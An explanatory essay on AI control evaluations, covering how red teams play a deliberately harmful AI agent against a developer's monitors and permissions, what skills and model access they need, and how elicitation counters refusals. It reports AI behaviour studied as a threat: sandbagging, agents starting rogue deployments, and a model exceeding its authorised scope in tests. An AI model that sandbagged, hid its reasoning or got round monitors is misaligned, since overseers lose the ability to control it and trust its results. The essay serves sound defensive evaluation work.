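# How strong a red team a developer needs before its AI control evaluations can be believed

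## What is a control evaluation, and why does its result depend on the red team?

A control evaluation tests whether a developer's safeguards would prevent serious harm if the developer's own AI system were deliberately trying to cause it. The safeguards are the monitoring, permissions, isolation and human review around the system. This matters most when AI companies use their own systems much like staff, letting them write code, run experiments and read internal files for hours at a stretch. During the test, the evaluators assume that the system intends harm, even if they don't believe it does, and find out how far it would get.

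*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two lines of defence. The first is training a model to behave as its designers want. The second, called AI control, combines monitoring and computer security, which together should prevent severe harm even if the training has failed. A control evaluation tests the monitoring and security on the assumption that the training did fail.

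In a control evaluation, the red team is the people and tools that play the attacker, while the blue team builds and runs the safeguards under test. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the names come from military war games in which American planners set their own "blue teams" against enemy "red teams". Security specialists borrowed the terms for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed them from the security specialists. The red team's main product is an attack policy, a rule for when the AI system attacks and what it attempts. A poor policy would be to attempt the forbidden action on every task. Another would be to work honestly except on one rare kind of task. The model (or a person in its place) carries out the policy while the safeguards run as they would in normal use, and someone counts how many attempts the safeguards stopped.

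Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. Without it, a model may carry out a good attack policy clumsily, refuse to take part, or deliberately underperform. The safeguards then catch it, and the developer mistakes the model's poor performance for strong safeguards.

### How it differs from capability tests and misuse tests

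A company might use an AI coding agent to edit its software. Capability tests check whether the agent can write working malicious code, and misuse tests check whether an outsider could get it to do so. A control evaluation checks whether a monitor or reviewer would stop the agent if it tried, on its own initiative, to put such code into the company's software.

Testers often use the terms "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably, according to CSET's report on a workshop it held in December 2024. The participants agreed that nobody yet has best practices for adversarial testing. Capability tests of the kind that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes look for dangerous knowledge or skills. They usually include no safeguards, so a developer may have good control over a model with a frightening score, and a mild score is little evidence of whether the monitors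 work. Red-teaming also differs from benchmarks, which use fixed inputs, in being dynamic and adversarial, according to the glossary of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). A red team that ran the same attacks every year, whatever the blue team had changed, would in effect be running a benchmark.

Misuse tests differ from control evaluations in that the attacker is a human rather than the model itself. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for testing misuse (automated assessments, expert red-teaming, and trials that measure how much a model helps people) and notes that each rests on assumptions about the threat actor. In one such trial, from March 2026, Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave novices access to several leading models and compared their performance on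 biosecurity tasks with that of novices who had only internet search. Much of the defence against human attackers is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but that training gives no protection in a control evaluation, where the harmful plan is the model's own.

A company with a practised misuse red team may still lack a control red team, because the two start with different access. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* plans misuse tests in which the red team attacks through the public interface, through the interface for further training, or with stolen model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). An AI agent working inside the company needs none of these routes, because it already has access to the company's systems, with whatever permissions the company gave it. Some of the paper's advice on misuse testing also applies to control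 tests. A real attacker may put in far more effort than a test team can, so the paper proposes giving the red team some advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser alarm thresholds. The researchers expect to stress-test their defences against misaligned models in a similar way.

### The lowest value over the attacks tried

Suppose that when the system follows attack policy *a*, the safeguards catch a share *s(a)* of its attempts. What the developer would like to know is the lowest *s(a)* over every attack policy that the system could carry out. A system bent on harm, and clever enough to tell its options apart, would pick the policy with that value, which is therefore called the worst-case attack. Nobody can write down every policy, though. The red team tries a handful, and the developer reports the lowest value in the handful:

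reported safety = min *s(a)* over the attacks tried

true worst-case safety = min *s(a)* over all attacks the system could carry out

The reported figure is the lowest value among the attacks the red team tried. An untried attack might produce a lower value, so the reported figure is an upper limit on the true one. If the red team tries another attack, the figure drops if that attack beats all the earlier ones and otherwise stays the same.

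The result of a control evaluation can depend heavily on how strong the red team is. Suppose exactly five attacks are possible against a set of safeguards. A weak red team finds three of them, and a strong one finds all five.

| Attack (invented) | Share of attempts caught | Misses per 1,000 attempts | Found by the weak team | Found by the strong team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 10 | yes | yes |
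| B | 97% | 30 | yes | yes |
| C | 92% | 80 | yes | yes |
| D | 80% | 200 | no | yes |
| E | 55% | 450 | no | yes |

The weak team reports 92 per cent, or 80 misses per 1,000 attempts. The strong team tests the same safeguards and reports 55 per cent, or 450 misses, more than five times as many. A developer with only the weak team would have gone ahead on the 92 per cent figure without knowing about attack E. If two developers with identical safeguards published these two figures, the one with the better red team would look more dangerous.

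The evaluation reports the minimum catch rate because it assumes an attacker who picks the attack least likely to be caught. The average catch rate, which is 96 per cent over the weak team's three attacks and just under 85 per cent over all five, describes an attacker who picks at random.

Researchers who study image classifiers have reasoned this way for years. In their tests, an attacker alters a picture's pixels very slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Checking every possible small alteration is computationally intractable, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, so researchers run a particular attack and treat the classifier's accuracy under that attack as an upper bound on its true robustness. A stronger attack gives a lower figure and a tighter bound. Control evaluators have a harder problem, because image researchers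 can state exactly which alterations are allowed, while no one has a comparable definition of everything an AI agent might try inside a company's computer systems.

The argument needs three qualifications. First, it concerns true catch rates, but a red team estimates each *s(a)* from a limited number of attempts, so the reported figures may be slightly too high or too low. Second, the attacks must be ones that the AI system could carry out. If a human expert plays the system and uses a trick that is beyond it, the reported figure may be below the true worst case, and the developer will worry more than it needs to. Third, the figure can rise when the blue team repairs something. If the blue team closes off attack E completely and changes nothing else, the worst case in the example becomes 80 per cent. This improvement in safety comes from changing the safeguards, and the developer could make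 the change only because somebody had found attack E.

Red teams differ in practice, though it is hard to say by how much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a wide survey of research on AI risks, cites work in which the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools each changed the outcome significantly. The report also warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, since red teams with little access or few resources often miss bugs. CSET likewise notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. A clean result, in which the red team finds no successful attack, therefore means little until we know how likely that team was to find one.

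### Why a developer cannot inherit the result

Suppose a developer with good control techniques (the sharing developer) gives them to another (the recipient developer), along with a careful evaluation by a strong red team. Even if the recipient installs the same monitor and copies the same rules for human review, it can't quote the evaluation's figure as its own, because that figure described the techniques in the sharing developer's setting, and almost everything about the recipient's setting is different.

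A more capable model can carry out more attack policies, so the worst case is the minimum over a larger set. In the invented example, if the sharing developer's model could not carry out attack E, then 80 per cent was the true worst case for that developer. With the same safeguards and a model that can carry out attack E, the worst case is 55 per cent.

Tools and permissions have a similar effect. An agent that may only propose changes to code has fewer ways to do damage than one that may also install software or open network connections. The sharing developer's red team had no reason to try attacks that required access its own system did not have.

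The number of reviewers and the number of actions agents take change the catch rates themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor raises a false alarm on one ordinary action in 1,000. If a developer's agents take 100,000 actions a day, its reviewers get 100 false alarms and can read them all. At a second developer, whose agents take two million actions a day, the same monitor raises 2,000 false alarms, and the same number of reviewers will skim them or ask for a higher alarm threshold. Either way, the second developer will miss some attacks that the first caught.

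A developer that adopts another developer's safeguards can rely on the original evaluation result only as far as the two set-ups match. Beyond that, someone also has to redo the attacks in the place where the safeguards now run. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out, for image classifiers, that an attack's strength depends on the defence it is meant to evaluate. The strongest attack against the original installation may therefore be weak against the copy. CSET adds that most AI red-teaming exercises test a model in isolation, although weaknesses also arise from how the model interacts with the services around it. This matters especially for control evaluations, because what they test is the model's surroundings.

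### Assessments at four companies, and a European rule

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this kind of risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). Each also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how its staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

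This exercise was broader than a control evaluation and overlapped with one only in assessing "opportunity", meaning whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. On opportunity, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessors judged that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. They also had the results of one red-teaming exercise, in which a staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security from the inside. METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI in October 2026. The *Frontier Risk Report* is not a suitable basis for ranking the companies, because they could redact information or leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the release of their non-public information, and METR says it avoided salient comparisons between them. METR tentatively planned to repeat the process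 in late 2026.

In Europe, this kind of testing has some basis in regulation. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. The Act applies whether or not a developer signs. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers, which include requests for information, access to models and recalls, began on 2 August 2026.

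In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues covers red teams in Appendix 3.3. Signatories agree to assess how well their safety mitigations work, "including under adversarial pressure", and to do so more broadly and deeply the more their judgement of acceptable risk depends on those mitigations. The two examples of adversarial pressure, fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its refusals), both concern misuse. However, the chapter also lists loss of control as a risk that every signatory must assess, and it classes sabotage by models as an insider threat. A signatory whose case for safety relied on monitors around its own agents would struggle to explain why nobody had attacked the monitors. Appendix 3.3 requires "at least state-of-the-art techniques" for the attacks but doesn't specify what share of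 weaknesses a red team should be able to find.

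## What skills must the red team have?

A red team for control evaluations needs five skills: machine-learning engineering, offensive computer security, knowledge of the developer's own infrastructure, the ability to plan as an adversary would, and experimental design. Hardly anyone has all five, so the team needs several people. A team that lacks one of these skills can still finish the test and report a catch rate, but that rate leaves out the attacks that nobody on the team knew how to make.

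### What a test misses without each skill

Machine-learning engineers do the elicitation, so without them the team tests a less capable attacker than the developer's own model. They are also best placed to judge the monitor, which is often a language model itself. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a wrongly set permission, whereas AI models fail in ways that people don't predict and often can't explain afterwards. A security specialist who looks only for isolated mistakes may find none and pass a monitor that is unreliable on a whole class of actions.

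The red team must be skilled in offensive computer security, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission, because an AI agent acts through files, accounts and networks. A team without this skill will mostly test whether the monitor detects bad behaviour, and will assume that the logs are complete, the isolation holds and the permissions match the documentation.

Published papers suggest that few red teams cover both AI and conventional security. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about security red-teaming. All of the AI papers described a red team exploiting an AI component, but none reported scanning a system, analysing it for vulnerabilities or exploiting conventional software. None of the security papers described a red team exploiting an AI component. Papers leave things out, so the gap in practice may be narrower.

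Knowledge of the developer's infrastructure matters because an agent working inside the company can read its internal documentation and search its code. A red team that knows the infrastructure less well than the agent does will attack a simplified version of it. The team might not know, for instance, that nobody reviews Saturday's alerts until Monday. A developer that shares its control techniques with another cannot supply this knowledge along with them. The recipient's own engineers already have it, but they are often the people who installed the safeguards.

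Planning as an adversary means starting from a goal and working back to the easiest way of reaching it. Security teams prepare with threat modelling. They write down what a particular attacker wants, what resources it has and how it usually operates, and then act as that attacker would. Sinha and colleagues say that AI red teams often skip this step and chase small gains in an attack's success rate without asking what damage the attack would do. In a control evaluation, such a team will list many caught and missed actions but may never notice that two minor misses add up to a serious one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the disloyal insider is the closest existing threat model for a misaligned AI system.

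Good planning can make up for ordinary tools. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a classified American exercise from 1997. A red team from the National Security Agency simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment, and the defences still proved inadequate.

A red team needs skill in experimental design, which is easy to overlook because a team can find real weaknesses without it. Suppose a team tries 20 attacks, 20 times each, and the safeguards' true catch rate is 90 per cent for every attack. There is about a 59 per cent chance that, by luck alone, at least one attack gets through five or more times, which would put its measured catch rate at 75 per cent or lower. If the team reports the lowest of its 20 figures, it may well be reporting noise. To avoid this, the team should run the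 best-looking attack again and report the figure from the new attempts.

The opposite mistake is to give up too soon. If a team drops every attack whose first ten attempts fail, it will drop an attack that succeeds one time in 20 about 60 per cent of the time.

### The effect of the red team's instructions

Someone must also write the red team's instructions, and the wording affects what the team finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured this effect using an AI model as the attacker. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to autonomy) and named the harm at three levels of detail, from the broad category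 to one specific example, which gave 45 sets in total.

The attacking model produced 100 attack prompts from each set and used them against five open-weight models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable responses. Another model judged whether each response was harmful enough to count as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| How specifically they name the harm | broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
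| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | without 14.4%, with 21.7% |
| Explicit definition of harm | without 18.7%, with 15.1% |

Instructions with worked examples led to 50% more successes than instructions without them. Success partly recovered at the most specific level of instruction, but only for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, more specific instructions led to fewer successes. For comparison, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by about 1.31.

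All these effects are statistically significant but not large. The four properties in the table explained about 6 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Feffer and colleagues controlled only the kind of harm and how specifically the instructions named it. The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so some other feature of those instructions may have caused the difference. The main pattern held when a stronger commercial model was the attacker. However, every attacker was an AI model looking for harmful answers, so the study does not show how much the instructions would sway human experts attacking a monitor.

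Developers who compare catch rates should also compare the instructions they gave their red teams. If one developer told its red team to look only for sabotage of code, a clean result doesn't show whether an agent could copy data out of the company. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has a good deal of power over the result, which is awkward if that person also runs the blue team.

### Who counts as qualified

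Appendix 3.4 of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice gives indicative qualifications for individual model evaluators. An evaluator can qualify by having a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience, by having developed a widely used evaluation method, or by having done three years' relevant work.

These qualifications seem to be better evidence that someone is a good researcher than a good attacker. A doctorate or a popular evaluation method is decent evidence of skill in experimental design, and often in machine learning, but a person can have either without ever having attacked a system that someone else was defending. Three years of breaking into corporate networks would be much better evidence, but three years of writing security policy might also count as relevant work. A record of finding serious weaknesses in other people's systems, confirmed by the owners, would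 be more informative, but the list doesn't include it. EU financial regulation already has separate requirements for the testers who stage attacks on banks. Each item on the list also applies to one person rather than the team, so five machine-learning PhDs would qualify even if none of them could test the isolation.

Past exercises offer little guidance on what makes a team qualified. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which used human attackers, and sorted those 38 by several features where they could.

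| Feature | Number of exercises listed |
|---|---|
| Expertise | expert red-teamers 4, domain experts 9, crowdworkers 2, general public 1 |
| Duration | under an hour 2, hours to days 4, weeks 3 |
| People involved | under 100: 15, 100 to 999: 3, 1,000 or more: 1 |

Across the 38 exercises in this collection, domain experts, such as doctors who test a medical chatbot, outnumber people whose expertise is in attacking. One exercise used both. Only nine exercises have a listed duration, and none appears under both "expert red-teamers" and "weeks". Expert red-teamers may have spent weeks on some exercises without the published reports saying so, but a developer could not learn from this collection what skilled attackers achieve in three weeks as opposed to an afternoon.

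### One team with both skills, or two specialist teams

Banerjee and Aarne are concerned with attackers who secretly tamper with a model, for example by poisoning its training data. Such an attacker typically gets into the developer's infrastructure first and then exploits the machine-learning process. Security red teams excel at the first phase but typically lack expertise in attacks on machine learning. Machine-learning specialists understand the second phase but may lack the practical skills to run a long covert operation at the level of a nation-state.

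Few teams have deep expertise in attacking both infrastructure and the machine-learning process, so Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing the work. American intelligence agencies would try to break into the infrastructure, and specialist firms would separately attack the machine-learning process, assuming they had already been given a certain level of access. The specialists would begin with every advantage, including full knowledge of the defences, and lose some of these advantages each round until the organisers could see how much defence is enough to stop them.

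This proposal is sensible where one phase simply follows the other, but it works less well where a weakness looks harmless until somebody combines it with knowledge from the other field. This happened in July 2025, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out computer tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's team, which had expertise in both cybersecurity and the security of AI agents, found two new weaknesses and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. By combining both kinds of skill, the team then turned the weaknesses into an attack that worked about half the time.

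A team with only security skills might have dismissed the two weaknesses as harmless, and a team with only AI skills might never have found them. This is a single case, reported by the company that made the product. NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, confirms that CAISI worked with OpenAI and has experts in both fields, but it refers readers to the companies' posts for the improvements that followed. The case also involved a hypothetical outside attacker rather than the model itself. Still, an AI system that writes software and knows something about how language models behave has both kinds of knowledge, so a control red team should have both too.

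Sinha and colleagues would go further and make AI red-teaming a branch of security red-teaming. They argue that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness is an "AI problem" or a "software problem". This is their reply to the objection that AI differs so much from other software that the structure of security red-teaming would stifle AI red-teaming. The reply is persuasive for control evaluations, where the safeguards combine models and ordinary software. A developer that can only staff two separate specialist teams could at least have each team read the findings that the other dismissed.

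### Which attackers a commercial red team can imitate

A developer without these skills might hire people who have them, but how much that would help depends on the attacker it has in mind. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda informed by interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, uses a scale of "operational capacity" (OC) for attackers. The table below lists the resources that Banerjee and Aarne give for each level, and its last column gives the judgement of Gekker and colleagues.

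| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources | Can a commercial red team imitate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | Persistent non-state groups | 10 professionals, up to $1 million | Generally yes, often at a high price |
| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million | For some of them |
| OC5 | The most capable nation-states | 1,000 people over several years, up to about $1 billion | Not fully |

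Gekker and colleagues want a specification written for top-tier red-teaming, because developers often give their red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, or have no way to enforce repairs. For each level of attacker, the specification would set the team's size and expertise, the length of the exercise, how much internal code the team sees at the start and how complex its malware may be. At OC5, no team can match the real attacker's skill, so the specification would partly compensate by giving the team advantages such as insider credentials, physical access to buildings and full knowledge of the system. It would also set deadlines for repairs, for example two weeks for an urgent weakness and four for a high-priority one, and require the team to retest afterwards.

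The experts consulted for the paper ranked this specification second among all the proposals for cost-effectiveness. Three authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendation. RAND, where several other authors work, had independent reviewers check for that bias. The claim that no commercial service can fully imitate a top nation-state is perhaps more believable because it comes partly from a seller of such services.

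The specification covers human attackers who want to steal a model or sabotage a developer's work, and an AI system is hard to place on its scale. An AI system may be less skilled than a state's best hackers but start from a better position, inside the company. A control red team can therefore borrow the idea of granting advantages, but it should choose them to match what the developer's own agents can reach. Gekker and colleagues treat AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure as a separate priority, whose threat models have yet to be written.

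### When the red team is also the blue team

At a small developer, the only people able to attack the safeguards may be the people who built them. Ordinary red-teaming has mixed roles too. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people connected to red-teaming in China, including engineers who carried out red-teaming tasks and product managers responsible for them. A product manager with a launch date has a reason to prefer few findings, and an engineer who attacks her own monitor has a reason to stop early, since each weakness she finds means more work for her and shows that she missed something. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) mentions a wider concern among researchers that red-teaming is sometimes more performance than risk reduction.

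Even perfectly honest engineers would struggle to test their own safeguards, because they will try the attacks they can think of, and they have already defended against those. Suppose ten attacks are possible, and the builders thought of eight and blocked them all. When they test the safeguards, they try the same eight and find no problems, although the other two would still work. A second team with a 50% chance of thinking of any given attack has a 75% chance of finding at least one of those two. Its test is much more useful, even though the team is weaker overall. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because people with similar training tend to overlook similar things.

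Using a separate red team has drawbacks, though. If a developer has four capable engineers and assigns two to the attack, only two are left to build the safeguards, and Gekker and colleagues describe the supply of people with the right expertise as limited. The red team also needs time to learn infrastructure that the builders already know. Finally, the two teams have to agree on goals, limits and reporting, which Sinha and colleagues consider essential whenever a red team and its host are different groups.

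Keeping the red and blue teams separate can also slow learning. Gekker and colleagues recommend "purple-teaming", in which attackers and defenders simulate attacks, test detection and make repairs together. They argue that this yields richer findings than either side working alone, because the defenders can adapt at once, but they do not measure the difference. But a blue team that watches every attack may tune its safeguards to those particular attackers. Gekker and colleagues also want auditors to rotate and to stay apart from advisers, so they evidently do not regard joint exercises as a substitute for an independent test.

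Two separate organisations can still work quickly together. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week while UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. OpenAI had to build special configurations for these tests, which would be harder for a small developer.

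The easiest useful separation for such a developer is to have someone other than the builders decide which attacks to try and whether each attempt succeeded. The builders can still explain their systems, answer questions and fix the problems the red team finds.

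## What access to the model and the systems around it does the red team need?

A skilled red team also needs a model that attacks as well as it can. The model may fall short because it refuses to attack, because it underperforms on purpose, or because the team never finds the set-up in which it does best. How far the team can correct these problems depends largely on what the developer lets it see and change.

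### Refusal, deliberate underperformance and a poor set-up

Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, and a request to sabotage the company's code sounds like one, so the model may refuse. The red team can usually see an outright refusal in the transcript. But the model may also agree and then produce a weak attack, which the team can mistake for a lack of ability.

A red team's job gets harder as the developer's training improves. OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their intended scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. This is a good sign about how Astra tends to behave, but a red team running a control evaluation would have to get it to do something it never did in OpenAI's test.

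In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators would notice sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. One group prepared five language models, two of which it had trained to do worse than they could on certain tests. A second group, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it would have deployed was one of the two underperformers. With a further 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it judged two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

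However, training on a single correct demonstration of the test returned both underperforming models to full performance. The second group ran out of time to try this on one of the models, so the researchers established that result afterwards. The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, which made it an unreliable way to catch sandbagging. This matters little to a control red team, which wants a strong attacker and doesn't need to know why the earlier version was weak.

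Getting the demonstration is the harder problem for a control red team. Somebody can write out the correct answer to a quiz question, but in a control evaluation the correct answer is a successful attack, which the team is still looking for. Its members can demonstrate smaller steps, such as finding a flaw in a practice system, but they shouldn't assume that training on those steps will carry over to the whole attack. Taylor and colleagues found that neither training on other tests, where the models were not underperforming, nor training against refusals restored performance.

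Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags because of its own goals may be harder to correct than one trained to sandbag. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a model that recognises it is being trained to stop sandbagging may keep hiding its abilities.

A model trying its best can also attack badly if the team gives it poor prompts, the wrong tools or too little time. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the set-up is a claim about only one test configuration. It cites 2024 work by METR in which elicitation made much more difference than model version on certain tasks for AI agents.

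Computing time alone can change how strong an attacker the red team tests. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a workable attack in one attempt. If attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one in ten attempts. A red team with only enough computing time for one attempt is therefore testing a much weaker attacker than a company could face if its agents run all day.

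### What each kind of access adds

A red team can run an attack policy and count how many attempts the safeguards catch just by sending prompts and reading the outputs. But this access leaves the team dependent on its own ingenuity. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that sampling cannot cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the result is sensitive to the elicitation techniques the evaluator uses.

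Raw reasoning text helps the team tell why an attack failed. If the model wrote that it would give a wrong answer on purpose, the failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. In an experiment on the language model Kimi K2.6, *Propensities Please* (2026) counted an answer as sandbagged only if it was wrong and a second model judged the error deliberate after reading the full transcript, including the reasoning. The experiment used only questions that Kimi K2.6 had answered correctly under neutral conditions. A control red team could make a similar comparison by giving the model a harmless task that needs the same skills as the attack.

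Reasoning text can leave out some of a model's thinking. OpenAI measures how often Astra thinks about how it will be graded or monitored, but stresses that this covers only what the model writes down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough guess that, with no written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes. It might therefore plan a short attack without writing any of the plan down.

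A helpful-only model avoids the problem of refusals because it hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It may still sandbag, since training against refusals failed to restore performance in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues. The team should also check that the helpful-only version is as capable as the version in use, because the two were trained differently.

A red team that can train the model further, rather than only prompt it, can remove some of the model's unwillingness and give it practice at the task. *Exploration Hacking* notes that a developer has a stronger case for safety if a dangerous ability fails to appear even after training.

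Internal activations are the numbers a model computes as it works. Taylor and colleagues used simple detectors called linear probes to look for signs of deception in them. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models across many tests, but they also raised false alarms, and the evaluators didn't trust them enough to rely on them. A control red team needs activations mainly to check whether the attacker is really trying. If one of the safeguards uses activations, the team also needs them to understand what it is attacking.

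The red team can learn about the systems and procedures around the model from documents, code and conversations with staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is moving towards work as an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with access close to an employee's). But the monitoring example is hard to dispute, because querying a model will not reveal that one of its deployments has no monitor.

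### Depth of access against security

Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model into four levels of depth. Their taxonomy is for outside evaluators who test dangerous capabilities, but most of it also applies to a red team.

| Depth | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| None before release | Use the product that every customer gets |
| Black-box | Query the model before release, possibly with raw reasoning text, a helpful-only version or the filters switched off |
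| Grey-box | Also train the model on the evaluator's own data, and see output probabilities and some activations |
| White-box | Also read and change all activations, set the objective of the training, and inspect the filters directly |

They treat information about the model as a second category and time as a third. The information includes the model's training data, its configuration in use, the company's internal evaluations and its safety mitigations. The three categories interact, since an evaluator with a week won't read a thousand pages of documentation, but one can't simply replace another. For example, some hidden behaviours are very hard to find with queries alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data.

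Deeper access makes the results more reliable but increases the developer's risk. An evaluator who sees output probabilities might infer details of the model's design, and one with access to activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust a model) might recover parts of the model itself. If a record of ways to bypass the filters leaked, it would help real attackers, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Research on elicitation carries a similar risk. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) offers auditors a way to design interventions that bring out abilities a model is withholding, but acknowledges that a bad actor could use it to train models whose sandbagging resists those interventions.

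Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, audit trails, confidentiality agreements and work on the developer's premises. For example, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, their researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Charnock and colleagues conclude that grey-box access with substantial information is "clearly within reach" for leading companies. They base this judgement on practice elsewhere and offer no data on how often evaluators leak.

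A control red team needs different kinds of access from a team testing capabilities. Charnock and colleagues reserve the filters' thresholds and the internal rules on employee access for their highest level of access. A control red team should get both early, because an AI agent working inside the company may be able to read them. White-box access to the model can often wait until the team suspects that the attacking model is holding back.

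### The European access list and its elicitation standard

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, by Samwald and colleagues, covers most of these kinds of access. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams receive adequate access to the model. As appropriate, this includes:

- activations, gradients and raw output scores
- chains of thought and other technical details
- the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists.

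Teams also receive information where appropriate, including the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. They get engineering support too, partly to help them find software bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. Signatories must take the security risks of deeper access into account.

The list provides for ample access to the model but little access to the systems around it. It omits the monitor's code, the record of past alerts and the permissions of the company's agents. Charnock and colleagues infer from Appendix 3.3 that evaluators need substantial information about safety mitigations. That inference seems right, but a signatory could read the text more narrowly.

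Appendix 3.2 commits signatories to elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, for example by adjusting computing time, tools and prompts and by training the model further. At a minimum, signatories must match both the elicitation abilities of the relevant "misuse actors" and the model's expected context of use, including its tools.

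At least one developer has a similar goal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which the resources for elicitation should reflect those available to the actors in each threat model. The paper gives this part of the framework a score of 75% and recommends more detail on the resources the developer assumed.

When the attacker is a person, a sensible benchmark is what human misusers could elicit from the model. In a control evaluation the attacker is the model, so the matching standard would be that the model in the test attacks at least as well as the deployed system could if it tried. This standard is often more demanding, because a human misuser may elicit only part of what the model can do. A system with a harmful plan of its own has no refusals to overcome, and it has all the documents, tools and running time that the company gives its agents,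 perhaps across many copies at once.

The misuse standard is stricter in one respect, because a person who has stolen a model's weights can retrain it, while an AI agent at work ordinarily can't retrain itself. A control red team should still train the model further, because the model may still refuse if the team uses only prompts. But the team should check that this training doesn't teach the model skills the deployed system lacks.

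The requirement to match the expected context of use covers tools and the software around the model, which is only part of what the red team needs. In its own test plan, the developer could also give the red team the same permissions and documents as its agents have, and at least as much running time as their longest jobs. It could also check that the model is about as skilful in the attack as on comparable harmless tasks, although a model that sandbagged on both would still pass.

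### What OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol

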